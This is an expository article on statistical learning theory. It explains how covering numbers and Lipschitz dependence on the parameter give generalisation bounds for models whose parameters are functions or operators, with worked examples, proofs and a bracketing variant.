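# Generalisation bounds for models with infinite-dimensional parameters: Lipschitz continuity and covering numbers

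## What is a generalisation bound, and when is a parameter infinite-dimensional?

A generalisation bound is a mathematical guarantee that limits how much worse a trained model does on new data than on its training data. Such bounds come from statistical learning theory, the mathematical study of when learning from examples works. Many classical bounds grow with the number of parameters in the model. Some models have an infinite-dimensional parameter, such as a function or an operator that turns one function into another, so no finite parameter count describes them. The usual way to get a bound for these models is to approximate the infinite set of allowed models with a finite set of representatives. This is possible if small changes to the parameter change the loss only slightly and finitely many small balls cover all the allowed parameters.

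### Risk, empirical risk and the gap

The training data are n examples z₁, …, zₙ, independent draws from one unknown probability distribution. Each example z = (x, y) pairs an input x with a target y. The model has a parameter θ, which ranges over a parameter set Θ that the designer fixes before seeing the data. A loss ℓ(θ, z) measures the model's error on one example. Two averages of this loss matter:

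R(θ) = the expected value of ℓ(θ, z) on a new example z (the *risk*)

Rₙ(θ) = (ℓ(θ, z₁) + … + ℓ(θ, zₙ)) / n (the *empirical risk*)

The difference R(θ) − Rₙ(θ) is the *generalisation gap*. Only Rₙ can be computed from the training data. An *empirical risk minimiser* θₙ is a parameter in Θ that minimises Rₙ.

The gap between training and test error can be very large. In the lecture notes *Statistical Learning Theory*, Sutherland (2025) fits polynomials of increasing degree to noisy points around a cubic curve. At degree 3, the mean squared error is 0.23 on the training points and 0.34 on new ones. At degree 14, the training error rounds to 0.00 and the test error is 778,473.

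The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) defines a generalisation bound as a function κ(δ, n) that shrinks to zero as n grows and, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the data, bounds the absolute value of the gap for every θ in Θ at once. The definition requires this for every data distribution, but many theorems cover only distributions that meet a stated condition, such as bounded inputs. One bound can hold for many distributions even though some kinds of example hardly ever turn up in training, because those examples are also unlikely to turn up later if new data come from the same distribution. The textbook illustrates this with a coffee drinker who never buys coffee under one euro. She learns nothing about cheap coffee from her ratings, but this matters little because she is unlikely to drink any later.

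A bound on the largest gap also limits how far θₙ can fall short of the best parameter in Θ. Let θ₀ be any other parameter in Θ. Adding and subtracting the empirical risks gives

R(θₙ) − R(θ₀) = [R(θₙ) − Rₙ(θₙ)] + [Rₙ(θₙ) − Rₙ(θ₀)] + [Rₙ(θ₀) − R(θ₀)]

≤ 2 × (the largest value of |R(θ) − Rₙ(θ)| over Θ).

The middle bracket is at most zero because θₙ minimises Rₙ, and each of the other two is at most the largest gap. Since θ₀ was arbitrary, the *excess risk* of θₙ, its risk minus the lowest risk in Θ, is at most twice the largest gap. This holds even if no parameter attains the lowest risk. An infinite Θ may also lack an empirical risk minimiser. We can then use a parameter whose training loss is within η of the lowest value, and the bound grows by η.

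### What the gap leaves out

Real training algorithms rarely find θₙ exactly, and Θ may not contain a good model in the first place. Ratti (2023), in *Learned reconstruction methods for inverse problems*, splits the risk of the parameter θ† that training actually returns into four pieces, which add up exactly:

- optimisation error, R(θ†) − R(θₙ), the effect of stopping somewhere other than the minimiser;
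- sample error, R(θₙ) minus the lowest risk in Θ, the effect of having n examples instead of the whole distribution;
- approximation error, the lowest risk in Θ minus the lowest risk any predictor could reach;
- irreducible error, that last quantity itself, which reflects noise in the problem.

The two-line proof above bounds only the sample error. Enlarging Θ lowers the approximation error but usually raises the bound on the sample error, so the choice of Θ is a compromise.

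Under Ratti's definition the optimisation error can be negative, because θₙ minimises only the training loss and a less accurate optimiser may find a parameter with lower risk. *The Modern Mathematics of Deep Learning* (2021) defines it on the training loss, as Rₙ(θ†) − Rₙ(θₙ), which is never negative. The excess risk over the best possible predictor is then at most the optimisation error, plus twice the largest gap, plus the approximation error. A bound on the largest gap is also useful by itself, because it applies to every parameter in Θ, including θ†, so the risk of the returned model is at most its training loss plus the bound.

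### Why a trained model needs more than Hoeffding's inequality

For one model that somebody fixed before seeing the data, the gap is easy to control. The losses ℓ(θ, z₁), …, ℓ(θ, zₙ) are independent random numbers with mean R(θ). If they all lie between a and b, Hoeffding's inequality gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|R(θ) − Rₙ(θ)| ≤ (b − a) √( log(2/δ) / (2n) ).

With a loss between 0 and 1, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the right-hand side is about 0.014. It depends on the model only through the range of its loss.

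The same step fails for θₙ, as Sutherland's *ERM with finite hypothesis classes* (2025) explains. Hoeffding's inequality requires independent losses, but θₙ depends on all the examples, so ℓ(θₙ, z₁) and ℓ(θₙ, z₂) are no longer independent.

Suppose, for example, that the targets are fair coin flips, so no predictor can have an error rate below one half. Take 1,024 predictors that also answer by coin flip, and test them all on ten examples. Any particular predictor gets all ten right with probability 1/1,024, but the probability that at least one does is about 63%. Choosing the predictor with the best score will therefore usually give one with a training error of zero and a risk of one half.

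The standard remedy is *uniform convergence*, which means controlling the gap for all of Θ at once. If the gap is small everywhere in Θ, it is small at θₙ, however the data led to that choice. For a finite set of N parameters, one applies Hoeffding's inequality to each parameter and adds up the N failure probabilities, which replaces log(2/δ) by log(2N/δ). With the numbers above, going from one model to 1,024 raises the bound only from 0.014 to 0.023. For an infinite Θ, log N is infinite and the formula gives no useful bound. The argument can be extended because nearby parameters have nearly the same gap, but this requires a notion of "nearby".

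### Distances, Lipschitz maps and covers

A *metric* assigns a distance to every pair of points in a set. The distance is zero only from a point to itself, it is the same in both directions, and no detour through a third point is shorter than the direct way. A *norm* assigns a length to every vector, or to every function, and the length of the difference a − b is then a metric. For functions θ on [0,1] three norms are common:

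- the sup norm ‖θ‖∞, the greatest height of |θ(t)|;
- the L1 norm ‖θ‖₁ = ∫₀¹ |θ(t)| dt, the area between the graph and zero;
- the L2 norm ‖θ‖₂ = (∫₀¹ θ(t)² dt)^(1/2), a root-mean-square height.

On [0,1], the L1, L2 and sup norms satisfy ‖θ‖₁ ≤ ‖θ‖₂ ≤ ‖θ‖∞, and they can differ by large factors. A spike of height 1 and width 0.01 has sup norm 1, L2 norm 0.1 and L1 norm 0.01.

A map f is *Lipschitz* with constant L if the distance between f(a) and f(b) is never more than L times the distance between a and b. For a real-valued function of one real variable, this means its graph never has a slope steeper than L.

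An *ε-cover* of Θ is a set of centres in Θ such that every point of Θ lies within ε of some centre. The *covering number* N(ε) is the smallest number of centres in any ε-cover. The *metric entropy* is its logarithm, log N(ε), which is proportional to the number of yes/no answers needed to identify one centre. The interval [−1,1] needs 10 centres at ε = 0.1. If distance is the largest coordinate difference, the cube [−1,1]^q needs at most 10^q centres, so its metric entropy is at most q log 10, or about 2.3q.

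Some authors also allow centres outside Θ. This can lower the covering number, but doubling the radius turns any such cover into one with centres inside Θ, so the difference rarely matters. The cover and the Lipschitz constant must use the same metric, as Sutherland (2025) warns in *Infinite H with covering numbers*.

### Lipschitz in the parameter, not in the input

A model F_θ(x) can be Lipschitz in its input x or in its parameter θ. Lipschitz in the input means that for a fixed θ, a small change in x changes the prediction only a little. People usually mean this property when they discuss robustness to perturbed images. Lipschitz in the parameter means the same for a small change in θ with x fixed. Covering arguments on Θ need the model to be Lipschitz in the parameter, with a constant that holds for every example.

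Lipschitz continuity in the parameter and Lipschitz continuity in the input do not imply each other. Let θ and x be numbers in [−1,1]. The model that outputs θ when x ≥ 0 and −θ when x < 0 is 1-Lipschitz in θ, but for any θ ≠ 0 it is discontinuous at x = 0. The model that outputs 0 when θ < 0 and 1 otherwise is constant in x but discontinuous at θ = 0.

Even when a model is Lipschitz in both its input and its parameter, the two constants can be far apart. For a fully connected network with D hidden layers, at most w units per layer, weights of size at most B ≥ 1 and a standard activation such as ReLU, *Mathematical theory of deep learning* derives an input constant of (Bw)^(D+1). For inputs in [−1,1], its parameter constant is (2Bw)^D times the number of weights and biases. With two hidden layers, ten units in every layer and B = 1, the input constant is 1,000 and the parameter constant is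 132,000.

Lipschitz bounds with respect to the parameters are rarer than bounds with respect to the inputs. Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2024), in *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations*, contrast their own bound with the "widespread Lipschitz bounds with respect to the inputs". They also point out a weakness of measuring distance on the raw parameters. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights by 1,000 and dividing its outgoing weights by 1,000 changes the parameters but not the function the network computes. Lipschitz continuity in the parameter guarantees that close parameters give close models, but distant parameters can also give the same model, so a cover of Θ may use many balls for a single model.

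### Parameters that are functions or operators

Here, a parameter is infinite-dimensional when no finite list of numbers from bounded ranges can label all of Θ so that the function is a Lipschitz function of its label. The definition concerns the whole set Θ because a single number can label a family of quite complicated functions, such as sin(wt) for w between 0 and 1. If q numbers are enough to label Θ in this way, the metric entropy grows no faster than q log(1/ε) plus a constant as ε shrinks. Three examples show how infinite-dimensional parameters arise.

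The first is a network whose layers form a continuum. Marion (2023), in *Generalization bounds for neural ordinary differential equations and deep residual networks*, replaces the layer index with a time t in [0,1], so the weights become functions θ₁(t), …, θₘ(t). Marion requires these functions to be bounded and Lipschitz in t with some constant K. The parameter is infinite-dimensional for any K > 0, but if K = 0 the weights are constant in t and the parameter reduces to m numbers.

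The second example comes from inverse problems, where the task is to recover a signal x from indirect and noisy measurements y = Ax + noise, as in deblurring or X-ray tomography. A common method picks the signal that fits the measurements while keeping a penalty small. In *Learning the optimal Tikhonov regularizer for inverse problems*, Alberti, De Vito and colleagues (2021) learn the penalty ‖B⁻¹(x − h)‖² from data. The parameter is the pair (h, B), where h is a reference signal, itself a function, and B is an operator that acts on signals. They prove that, for squared error, setting h to the mean of the signals and B to the square root of their covariance is an optimal choice for any measuring device A. A 2025 survey, *Operator learning meets inverse problems*, treats the same pair in infinite dimensions.

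The third is regression in which both input and output are functions, the subject of *Statistical inference for function-on-function linear regression* (2021). The natural linear model sends the input x to the function s ↦ ∫₀¹ k(s,t) x(t) dt. Its parameter is the kernel k, a function of two variables whose value k(s,t) is the weight of the input at t in the output at s.

A computer stores all three as finite lists of numbers. Marion mentions Fourier series, Chebyshev polynomials and splines as ways to store θ(t). But the length of the list only sets the resolution, and a user can increase it without changing the underlying model.

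### The running example

The simplest model with a function as its parameter keeps the integral and drops one of the two variables. The input x and the parameter θ are both functions on [0,1] with values in [−1,1]. The prediction is a single number,

F_θ(x) = ∫₀¹ θ(t) x(t) dt,

the target y lies in [−1,1], and the loss is the absolute error |F_θ(x) − y|. One might think of x as a season's temperature curve and y as the harvest, both rescaled. Then θ(t) is the weight that the model gives to the temperature at time t.

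Statisticians know this as the functional linear model, and *Functional Data Analysis* (2023) calls it probably still the most popular model for predicting a number from a curve. The usual version, as in *Functional L-Optimality Subsampling for Massive Data* (2021), has an intercept and assumes that the targets come from a true slope function plus noise. The running example doesn't assume this, and the pairs (x, y) may have any distribution within their ranges. Θ is a set of functions θ, and the main question for any bound is how large that set may be.

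Since |θ(t)x(t)| ≤ 1, the prediction lies in [−1,1] and the loss in [0,2]. Hoeffding's inequality therefore applies to any single θ with b − a = 2. The Lipschitz property takes one chain of inequalities. For any θ and θ′ in Θ and any example (x, y),

| |F_θ(x) − y| − |F_θ′(x) − y| | ≤ |F_θ(x) − F_θ′(x)|

= | ∫₀¹ (θ(t) − θ′(t)) x(t) dt |

≤ ∫₀¹ |θ(t) − θ′(t)| |x(t)| dt ≤ ‖θ − θ′‖₁.

The first step is the triangle inequality, and the last uses |x(t)| ≤ 1. So the loss is 1-Lipschitz in the parameter in the L1 norm, and also in the sup norm because the L1 norm never exceeds the sup norm. No smaller constant works in either norm. For example, if x(t) = 1 for all t, y = −1, θ = 1 and θ′ = 0, the losses are 2 and 1, and the distance between the parameters is 1 in both norms.

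The prediction is also 1-Lipschitz in the input. This constant comes from the bound on θ, whereas the constant in the parameter comes from the bound on x. If the inputs ranged up to 100 instead of 1, the prediction would be 100-Lipschitz in the parameter but still 1-Lipschitz in the input.

The L1 statement is stronger. Let θ jump from −1 to 1 at t = 0.50, and let θ′ make the same jump at t = 0.51. The two functions differ by 2 on an interval of length 0.01, so their L1 distance is 0.02, but their sup distance is 2, the largest possible between two parameters. Their losses differ by at most 0.02 on any allowed input. Any two such functions with different jump times are at sup distance 2, so a sup-norm ball of radius less than 1 contains at most one of them, and no finite number of these balls covers the family. In the L1 norm, about 1/ε balls of radius ε are enough.

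## Why does counting parameters give no bound here?

For a model with d numerical parameters, d enters the generalisation bound through a covering number. The bound for a finite set of models depends on the number of models only through its logarithm. The number of balls needed to cover a d-dimensional set grows roughly exponentially with d, so its logarithm is proportional to d. For a function-valued parameter, d is infinite, so this argument gives no finite bound.

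### How the count enters the bound

Let Θ be a ball of radius R in d-dimensional space, with the usual Euclidean distance, and let ε be at most R. Pick points in Θ one after another, each more than ε away from all the earlier ones, until no further point fits. These points form an ε-cover, because a point farther than ε from all of them would still fit. Now draw a ball of radius ε/2 around each point. The small balls do not overlap, and all of them lie inside a ball of radius R + ε/2. Volume in d dimensions scales as the radius to the power d, so the number of points is at most

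((R + ε/2) / (ε/2))^d = (1 + 2R/ε)^d ≤ (3R/ε)^d.

Conversely, the covering balls must together have at least as much volume as Θ, so N(ε) ≥ (R/ε)^d. With R = 1 and ε = 0.1, the covering number lies between 10^d and 21^d, and the metric entropy between 2.3d and 3.1d.

Younes (2025), in *Introduction to Machine Learning*, uses this volume argument to cover a family of functions that depends on its parameter in a Lipschitz way. To see what it gives for the gap, suppose that the loss lies in [0,1] and is L-Lipschitz in θ. Hoeffding's inequality and a sum over failure probabilities control the gap at the N centres. Moving from any θ to its nearest centre changes the risk and the empirical risk by at most Lε each. Choosing ε = 1/(L√n) then gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

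largest gap ≤ √( (d log(3RL√n) + log(2/δ)) / (2n) ) + 2/√n.

Ignoring the logarithm, this bound scales as √(d/n). With RL = 1, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, it is 0.075 for d = 10 and 0.55 for d = 1,000. Beyond about d = 3,400 it exceeds 1 and is useless, because the gap can never be above 1 for a loss in [0,1]. A sharper argument called chaining removes the factor log n, as Kakade shows in *Dudley's Theorem and Packing Numbers*, but √d remains.

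The bound goes to infinity as the number of parameters d does. A tighter upper estimate of the covering number would not help, because the lower estimate (R/ε)^d also diverges for every ε < R. In the L2 norm, a full ball of radius R in an infinite-dimensional space contains d-dimensional balls of radius R for every d, so no finite number of balls of radius ε < R can cover it.

### The VC-dimension version

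The other classical way of counting applies to classifiers with two outputs, +1 and −1. A class of classifiers *shatters* a set of points if, for every way of labelling the points, some classifier in the class produces those labels. The *Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension* v of the class is the size of the largest set it shatters. For linear classifiers on m inputs, v is m + 1, which is also the number of parameters (m weights and a threshold).

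An infinite class can label n points in only finitely many ways. If its VC dimension is v and n ≥ v, the number of ways is at most (en/v)^v, again a number raised to the power of a dimension. Younes applies this count to the training set together with an imaginary second sample of the same size. For the error rate, the result is that with probability at least 1 − δ every classifier in the class has

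risk − empirical risk ≤ √( (8/n) (v log(2en/v) + log(2/δ)) ).

With the same n and δ as before, the right-hand side exceeds 1 when v is greater than about 230. Ratti notes that the VC dimension is often d when the parameter set lies in a d-dimensional vector space, and that the resulting bound has no infinite-dimensional version.

If a class has infinite VC dimension, no uniform bound on the error rate holds for every data distribution. Suppose a class shatters a million points, and we label them in any fixed way and draw 10,000 training examples uniformly from them. Some classifier in the class is right on every training point and wrong on all the others, so its training error is zero and its risk is at least 99%.

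The running example has this problem if we turn it into a classifier by keeping only the sign of ∫₀¹ θ(t) x(t) dt. Restrict θ to K-Lipschitz functions, where 0 < K ≤ 2 and K can be as small as we like. Split [0,1] into m equal intervals, and let the input xᵢ be 1 on the i-th interval and 0 elsewhere. For any labels y₁, …, yₘ, let θ have a triangular bump of height K/(2m) on each interval, pointing up where yᵢ = +1 and down where yᵢ = −1. This θ is K-Lipschitz, and the integral for xᵢ is yᵢK/(4m²), which has the same sign as yᵢ. The class therefore shatters m points for every m, so its VC dimension is infinite.

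With K = 1 and m = 100, however, these predictions are only 0.000025 away from zero. The VC dimension depends only on their signs, but replacing such a θ by zero hardly changes the absolute loss in the original example. A covering number takes the size of the predictions into account, and it is finite at every radius for the K-Lipschitz functions.

### Storing the function on a finite grid

A computer stores θ as finitely many values, but taking d to be the number of stored values gives a bound that depends on the storage format. Suppose that θ in the running example is constant on 1,000 equal pieces of [0,1], so d = 1,000. If we store the same θ on 2,000 equal pieces, with each value written twice, every prediction stays the same, but d doubles and the leading term of the bound grows by a factor of about √2. Storing θ on ever finer pieces makes the bound arbitrarily large without changing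 the model.

Deep networks raise the same issue. In a residual network, each layer adds a correction to its input. Marion trained such networks with 30 units per layer and 1,000 layers on MNIST, which has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, and divided each correction by the number of layers. Each layer has a 30 × 30 weight matrix, so the layers together have 900,000 weights, and √(d/n) is about 3.9 even before any constants or logarithms. At depth 2,000 they would have 1.8 million weights, and √(d/n) would be about 5.5. But the depth can be doubled by using each matrix twice with half the step, which leaves the weights the same function of relative depth and changes the output only slightly.

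VC bounds grow even faster with depth. For plain feed-forward ReLU networks, Younes quotes an upper bound proportional, up to a logarithmic factor, to the number of weights times an average depth. If the layers are of equal size, doubling the depth roughly quadruples this bound.

A reasonable objection to the grid argument is that Θ does grow with the grid if training can set every value independently, because 2,000 free values can represent functions that 1,000 cannot. If the values range over [−1,1], the metric entropy in the sup norm at ε = 0.1 is about 2,300 for 1,000 values and 4,600 for 2,000, so in this case the parameter count is a fair measure of the size of Θ.

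Counting parameters overstates a model's complexity when neighbouring values must be close, as they are when the grid represents a function with limited slope. If each stored value differs from the next by at most K divided by the number of grid points, refining the grid adds values that can hardly vary independently. With K = 1 and the same range and radius, Marion's covering estimate bounds the metric entropy of a single weight by 19, however fine the grid. Under the same constraint, Marion bounds the generalisation gap for residual networks independently of depth. For inverse problems, one reason Ratti gives for working in infinite dimension from the start is that the guarantees then hold at every resolution.

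### One parameter with infinite VC dimension

The count can also be far too low. Consider the classifiers sign(sin(ωx)), whose only parameter is the frequency ω, and let ω be any real number. A worked exercise from the Czech Technical University gives an explicit frequency for any labelling of the points 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on. For m points, with cᵢ = 1 if the i-th label is −1 and cᵢ = 0 if it is +1, the frequency is

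ω = π (1 + 10c₁ + 100c₂ + … + 10^m cₘ).

At the j-th point, the angle is ω · 10^(−j). Its terms with i > j are even multiples of π, which leave the sine unchanged. The term with i = j is cⱼπ, which flips the sign exactly when the label is −1. The remaining terms add up to a positive number less than π/5, too little to change the sign. For the labels −1, +1, −1, the formula gives ω = 1,011π. The three angles are then 101.1π, 10.11π and 1.011π, and their sines are negative, positive and negative. This works for every m because ω/π can have enough digits to store any number of labels, so the VC dimension is infinite.

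*Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2026), a philosophical paper, contrasts the sine class with polynomials, whose VC dimension rises with the number of coefficients. It also points out that trivial redescriptions of a model can add or remove parameters. For example, writing ω as a + b gives the sine class two parameters but no new functions.

Redescribing a model can also turn many parameters into one. To store two numbers as one, alternate their decimal digits, so that 0.13 and 0.24 become 0.1234. This works for any finite list, so every model with d parameters has a version with a single parameter. This does not make the bound smaller, because decoding is not Lipschitz. For example, 0.0999 decodes to 0.09 and 0.99, while 0.1000 decodes to 0.10 and 0.00, so changing the code by 0.0001 changes the second number by 0.99.

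Now remove the sign from the sine class and limit the frequency. Take the functions sin(ωx) with ω in [0,W] and x in [0,1]. The sine has slope at most 1, so

|sin(ωx) − sin(ω′x)| ≤ |ω − ω′| x ≤ |ω − ω′|.

The model is 1-Lipschitz in ω, and about W/(2ε) intervals of length 2ε cover the parameter set, which is 5,000 intervals for W = 100 and ε = 0.01. The absolute loss with targets in [−1,1] has range 2, so with n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05 the generalisation gap is at most 0.07. Increasing W to ten billion raises the bound only to 0.10, because the bound depends on W through its logarithm.

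The range of frequencies does matter when it grows exponentially with the sample size. The formula above needs frequencies of order 10^n to produce arbitrary labels on n points. With W = 10^n, log N is at least 2.3n, so the covering bound exceeds 2, the full range of the loss. The bound should be useless in this case, because the model can fit arbitrary labels.

### Counting as a special case of metric entropy

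In finite dimensions, the metric entropy of the loss class is at most d log(3RL/ε), where d is the number of coordinates, R is the size of the parameter set and L is the sensitivity of the loss. Quoting only d is harmless when R and L are moderate, because they appear inside a logarithm. The sine class with unrestricted ω has d = 1 but infinite R, so this bound is infinite.

In deep networks, the output can be so sensitive to the weights that this sensitivity affects the bound substantially even inside a logarithm. *Multiscale Reward Hedging from Correct Demonstrations* (2026) considers ReLU networks with D layers, inputs of length at most R and weight matrices that stretch no vector by more than a factor S. Changing all the weights by a total distance r changes the output by at most R·S^(D−1)·√D·r. If S is above 1, the logarithm of the factor multiplying r grows in proportion to D, so the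 metric entropy grows like the number of weights times the depth. The VC bound for feed-forward networks has the same form.

Parameter counting in this form has always relied on Lipschitz continuity in the parameter, and recent work states this condition explicitly. In *The Price of Robustness*, von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) study whether classifiers need many parameters to be stable under small changes of the input. Their classifiers take the sign of a score g_w(x), where w lies in a subset of p-dimensional space with diameter A. They assume that the score is J-Lipschitz in w and cover the parameter set with at most (1 + 60AJ/ε)^p balls. The logarithm of this number gives the factor √p in their bound.

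A Lipschitz condition on the score alone is not enough. The scores w·tanh(x) with w in [−1,1] are 1-Lipschitz in w. The parameters w = 0.001 and w = −0.001 are very close, but the signs of their scores disagree at every x except 0. A cover of the parameters therefore does not give a cover of the classifiers in the sup norm. Von Berg and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring that the scores keep a minimum average distance from zero. The VC dimension works well for this family, which contains only two classifiers apart from the one at w = 0, although neither method is always better.

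The *Minkowski dimension* of a set is the limit of log N(ε) / log(1/ε) as ε shrinks to zero, where N(ε) is the set's covering number at scale ε. It is d for a ball in d dimensions and 1 for a smooth curve, even in a space with a million coordinates. Leroux, Marcus and Roger (2026), in *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds*, state a bound of order √(dimension × log n / n) that uses this dimension in place of the parameter count. The improvement is large when the dimension is much smaller than the number of parameters.

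Counting parameters does not help with sets of functions. For the K-Lipschitz functions on [0,1] with values in [−1,1], log N(ε) grows like 1/ε, which is faster than any multiple of log(1/ε), so the set has infinite Minkowski dimension. But N(ε) is finite for every ε, so a bound that uses N(ε) at one suitable radius still works.

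## How does Lipschitz dependence on the parameter turn a finite cover into a bound?

The previous section used a finite cover and a Lipschitz constant to bound the generalisation gap for a ball in d dimensions. The same argument works in infinite dimensions if finitely many balls of radius ε cover Θ.

Let G be the largest value of |R(θ) − Rₙ(θ)| over Θ, and write E for an expected value. Suppose that the loss lies in [0,b], that moving the parameter by a distance r changes the loss on every example by at most Lr, and that the covering number N = N(ε) is finite. Then, for n independent examples,

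E G ≤ 2Lε + b √( log(2N) / (2n) ),

and with probability at least 1 − δ,

G ≤ 2Lε + b √( log(2N) / (2n) ) + b √( log(1/δ) / (2n) ).

This is a *single-scale bound*, because it uses one cover at one radius.

### The proof

These steps follow Marion's proof for networks with continuous depth. His constants in front of the two square roots are twice as large because he uses only that the loss lies between −b and b, although a loss is never negative.

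1. Both risks are L-Lipschitz in θ. The constant L is usually a product. If changing the prediction by s changes the loss by at most As, and moving θ by r changes the prediction by at most Cr on every input, then L = AC. For the absolute error A = 1, and for the squared error with predictions and targets in [0,1] A = 2. The risk is an expected loss and the empirical risk an average loss, so neither can change by more than the loss on the worst example does. Hence |R(θ) − R(θ′)| ≤ L‖θ − θ′‖, and the same holds for Rₙ.

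2. Replacing θ by its nearest centre costs at most 2Lε. Let c be a centre within ε of θ. Then

   |R(θ) − Rₙ(θ)| ≤ |R(θ) − R(c)| + |R(c) − Rₙ(c)| + |Rₙ(c) − Rₙ(θ)| ≤ 2Lε + |R(c) − Rₙ(c)|.

So G ≤ 2Lε + M, where M is the largest gap at any of the N centres. This bound holds for every data set.

3. The expected value of M is at most b √(log(2N)/(2n)). M is the largest of 2N numbers, the differences R(c) − Rₙ(c) and their negatives. Each is an average of n independent terms with mean zero, and each term ranges over an interval of length b. For such an average X, Hoeffding's lemma (the main step in proving his inequality) gives E exp(λX) ≤ exp(λ²b²/(8n)) for every λ > 0. The exponential function is convex, and the largest of several positive numbers is at most their sum, so

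   exp(λ E M) ≤ E exp(λM) ≤ 2N exp(λ²b²/(8n)).

   Taking logarithms and dividing by λ gives E M ≤ log(2N)/λ + λb²/(8n). The best choice, λ = √(8n log(2N))/b, gives the stated bound.

4. G is rarely much larger than its expected value. Replacing one training example changes Rₙ(θ) by at most b/n for every θ at once, so it changes G by at most b/n. McDiarmid's inequality covers any function of n independent variables that changes by at most a when one of them changes. Such a function exceeds its expected value by t or more with probability at most exp(−2t²/(na²)). With a = b/n this is exp(−2nt²/b²), which equals δ when t = b √(log(1/δ)/(2n)).

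The bound for a finite set of models, which adds up the N failure probabilities (a *union bound*), can replace steps 3 and 4. With probability at least 1 − δ, it gives

G ≤ 2Lε + b √( log(2N/δ) / (2n) ).

This is never worse than the bound from the longer route, since log(2N/δ) = log(2N) + log(1/δ) and the square root of a sum is at most the sum of the square roots. McDiarmid's inequality is still useful because it turns any bound on E G into one that holds with high probability, including the sharper bounds that chaining gives. The covering step also works without Hoeffding's inequality. Von Berg and colleagues use covering to extend a bound on the Rademacher complexity of a finite class to an infinite one.

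The supremum of infinitely many random quantities need not have a well-defined expected value. This causes no trouble for E G if Θ is totally bounded, meaning that it has a finite cover at every radius. The centres of covers with radii 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on then form a countable set that comes arbitrarily close to every parameter. Because the gap is continuous in θ, G equals the supremum of the gap over this countable set.

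### The bound in the running example

In the running example, the loss lies in [0,2], L = 1 in the sup norm, and Θ is the set of 1-Lipschitz functions from [0,1] to [−1,1]. At ε = 0.1, Marion's covering estimate gives log N ≤ 19. With n = 10,000, rounding to a centre contributes 0.2 to the bound and the term for the centres contributes 0.063, so E G ≤ 0.263. With probability at least 95%, G is at most 0.267 by the union bound and at most 0.287 by McDiarmid's inequality. Most of the bound comes from rounding, and at ε = 0.03 the bound on E G drops to 0.163. The best choice of ε depends on how fast N(ε) grows as ε shrinks, which the section on rates covers.

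The same formula shows how many examples guarantee a gap of at most t. Spending half of t on rounding means taking ε = t/(4L), and the union bound then requires

n ≥ (2b²/t²) log( 2N(t/(4L)) / δ ).

For t = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the running example needs about 52,500 examples. Although the parameter has infinitely many dimensions, this number depends only on the metric entropy at radius 0.025. *How Much Data Is Enough?* (2025) makes the same point about vision–language models, which process images and text together. There, the parameter is the numerical encoding of the text prompt, and the required sample size depends on metric entropy rather than the encoding's length.

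### Covering the models instead of the parameters

An equivalent way to organise the proof is to transfer the cover from the parameters to the functions they define, and then forget the parameters. Define the distance between two models as the largest difference between their losses on any allowed example. If the loss is L-Lipschitz in θ, then

N(models, ε) ≤ N(Θ, ε/L).

To prove this, take a cover of Θ with radius ε/L and the models at its centres. Any θ lies within ε/L of some centre, so its model lies within L · ε/L = ε of that centre's model. Latorre (2014), in *Complexity Regularization and Local Metric Entropy*, states the lemma for maps between any two metric spaces.

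The constant L therefore converts distances between parameters into distances between models. *Super-fast Rates of Convergence for Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) treats L as a complexity measure by itself, but its value means little without the size of Θ. Dividing all parameters by 10 and multiplying them by 10 inside the model makes L ten times larger and Θ ten times smaller, so N(Θ, ε/L) stays the same.

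How tight the lemma's inequality is depends on the metric and the inputs. In the running example with the L1 norm, it is exact. For two parameters θ and θ′, let the input x(t) be 1 where θ(t) ≥ θ′(t) and −1 elsewhere, and let y = −1. The two losses then differ by exactly ‖θ − θ′‖₁, so the models have the same covering numbers as Θ. But if only constant inputs occur, each prediction depends on θ only through its average over [0,1]. A cover at ε = 0.1 then needs only 10 models, whereas Marion's estimate for Θ allows for about e¹⁹.

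In Latorre's version of a sharper theorem, two functions are close if they differ little on average over the training examples, and N is the expected covering number in this distance. The centres now depend on the data, so Hoeffding's inequality does not apply to them directly. The proof uses a hypothetical second sample and random signs, which makes the constants worse. For losses in [0,1], the probability that G exceeds t is at most 8N exp(−nt²/128) with N taken at radius t/8, while the simple argument gives 2N exp(−nt²/2) with N = N(t/(4L)). If the covering numbers were equal, the sharper theorem would need about 64 times as many examples, so it gives a better bound only when its covering number is much smaller.

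### The bracketing version

Sometimes no single constant L works for every example, but there is a factor m(z) that depends on the example, with

|ℓ(θ, z) − ℓ(θ′, z)| ≤ m(z) ‖θ − θ′‖.

A *bracket* is a pair of functions l ≤ u, and it contains every function that lies between them. Each centre c of an ε-cover of Θ gives a bracket from ℓ(c, z) − εm(z) to ℓ(c, z) + εm(z), which contains the loss of every θ within ε of c. These N(ε) brackets contain the whole class, and each has width 2εm(z), so in any norm the class needs at most N(ε) brackets of size 2ε‖m‖. This is Theorem 2.7.11 in van der Vaart and Wellner's textbook on empirical processes.

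Brackets are useful because they need very little from the loss. If f lies between l and u, then

(average of f) − (mean of f) ≤ [(average of u) − (mean of u)] + mean of (u − l),

where the average is over the training data, and a matching inequality with l holds in the other direction. So it is enough to control finitely many endpoints, and for these the ordinary law of large numbers applies as soon as their means are finite. If Θ has a finite cover at every radius and m has a finite mean, G therefore tends to zero with probability 1, though the argument gives no rate.

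*Monte Carlo Estimation for Imprecise Probabilities* (Decadt, de Cooman and De Bock, 2019) uses this to estimate the lowest expected value of a quantity over a set of probability distributions, from samples of one distribution. One example is the probability that a beam resting on a spring fails, where one input is normally distributed and only ranges are available for its mean and standard deviation. If the sampling distribution is narrower than some of the candidates, m(x) can be unbounded, so no uniform L exists. The mean of m(x) is still finite, and the estimate converges to the right value. *Uniform Limit Theorems for Diffusion Means on Compact Riemannian Manifolds* (2026) uses the same link between covers and brackets for averages of data on curved spaces. Its aim is a central limit theorem that holds uniformly over the class, which requires the number of brackets to grow slowly enough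 as they shrink.

### Which step uses which condition

- Independent examples enter in steps 3 and 4. Steps 1 and 2 hold for any data, but if all n examples were copies of one draw, the gap at a centre would not shrink with n at all.

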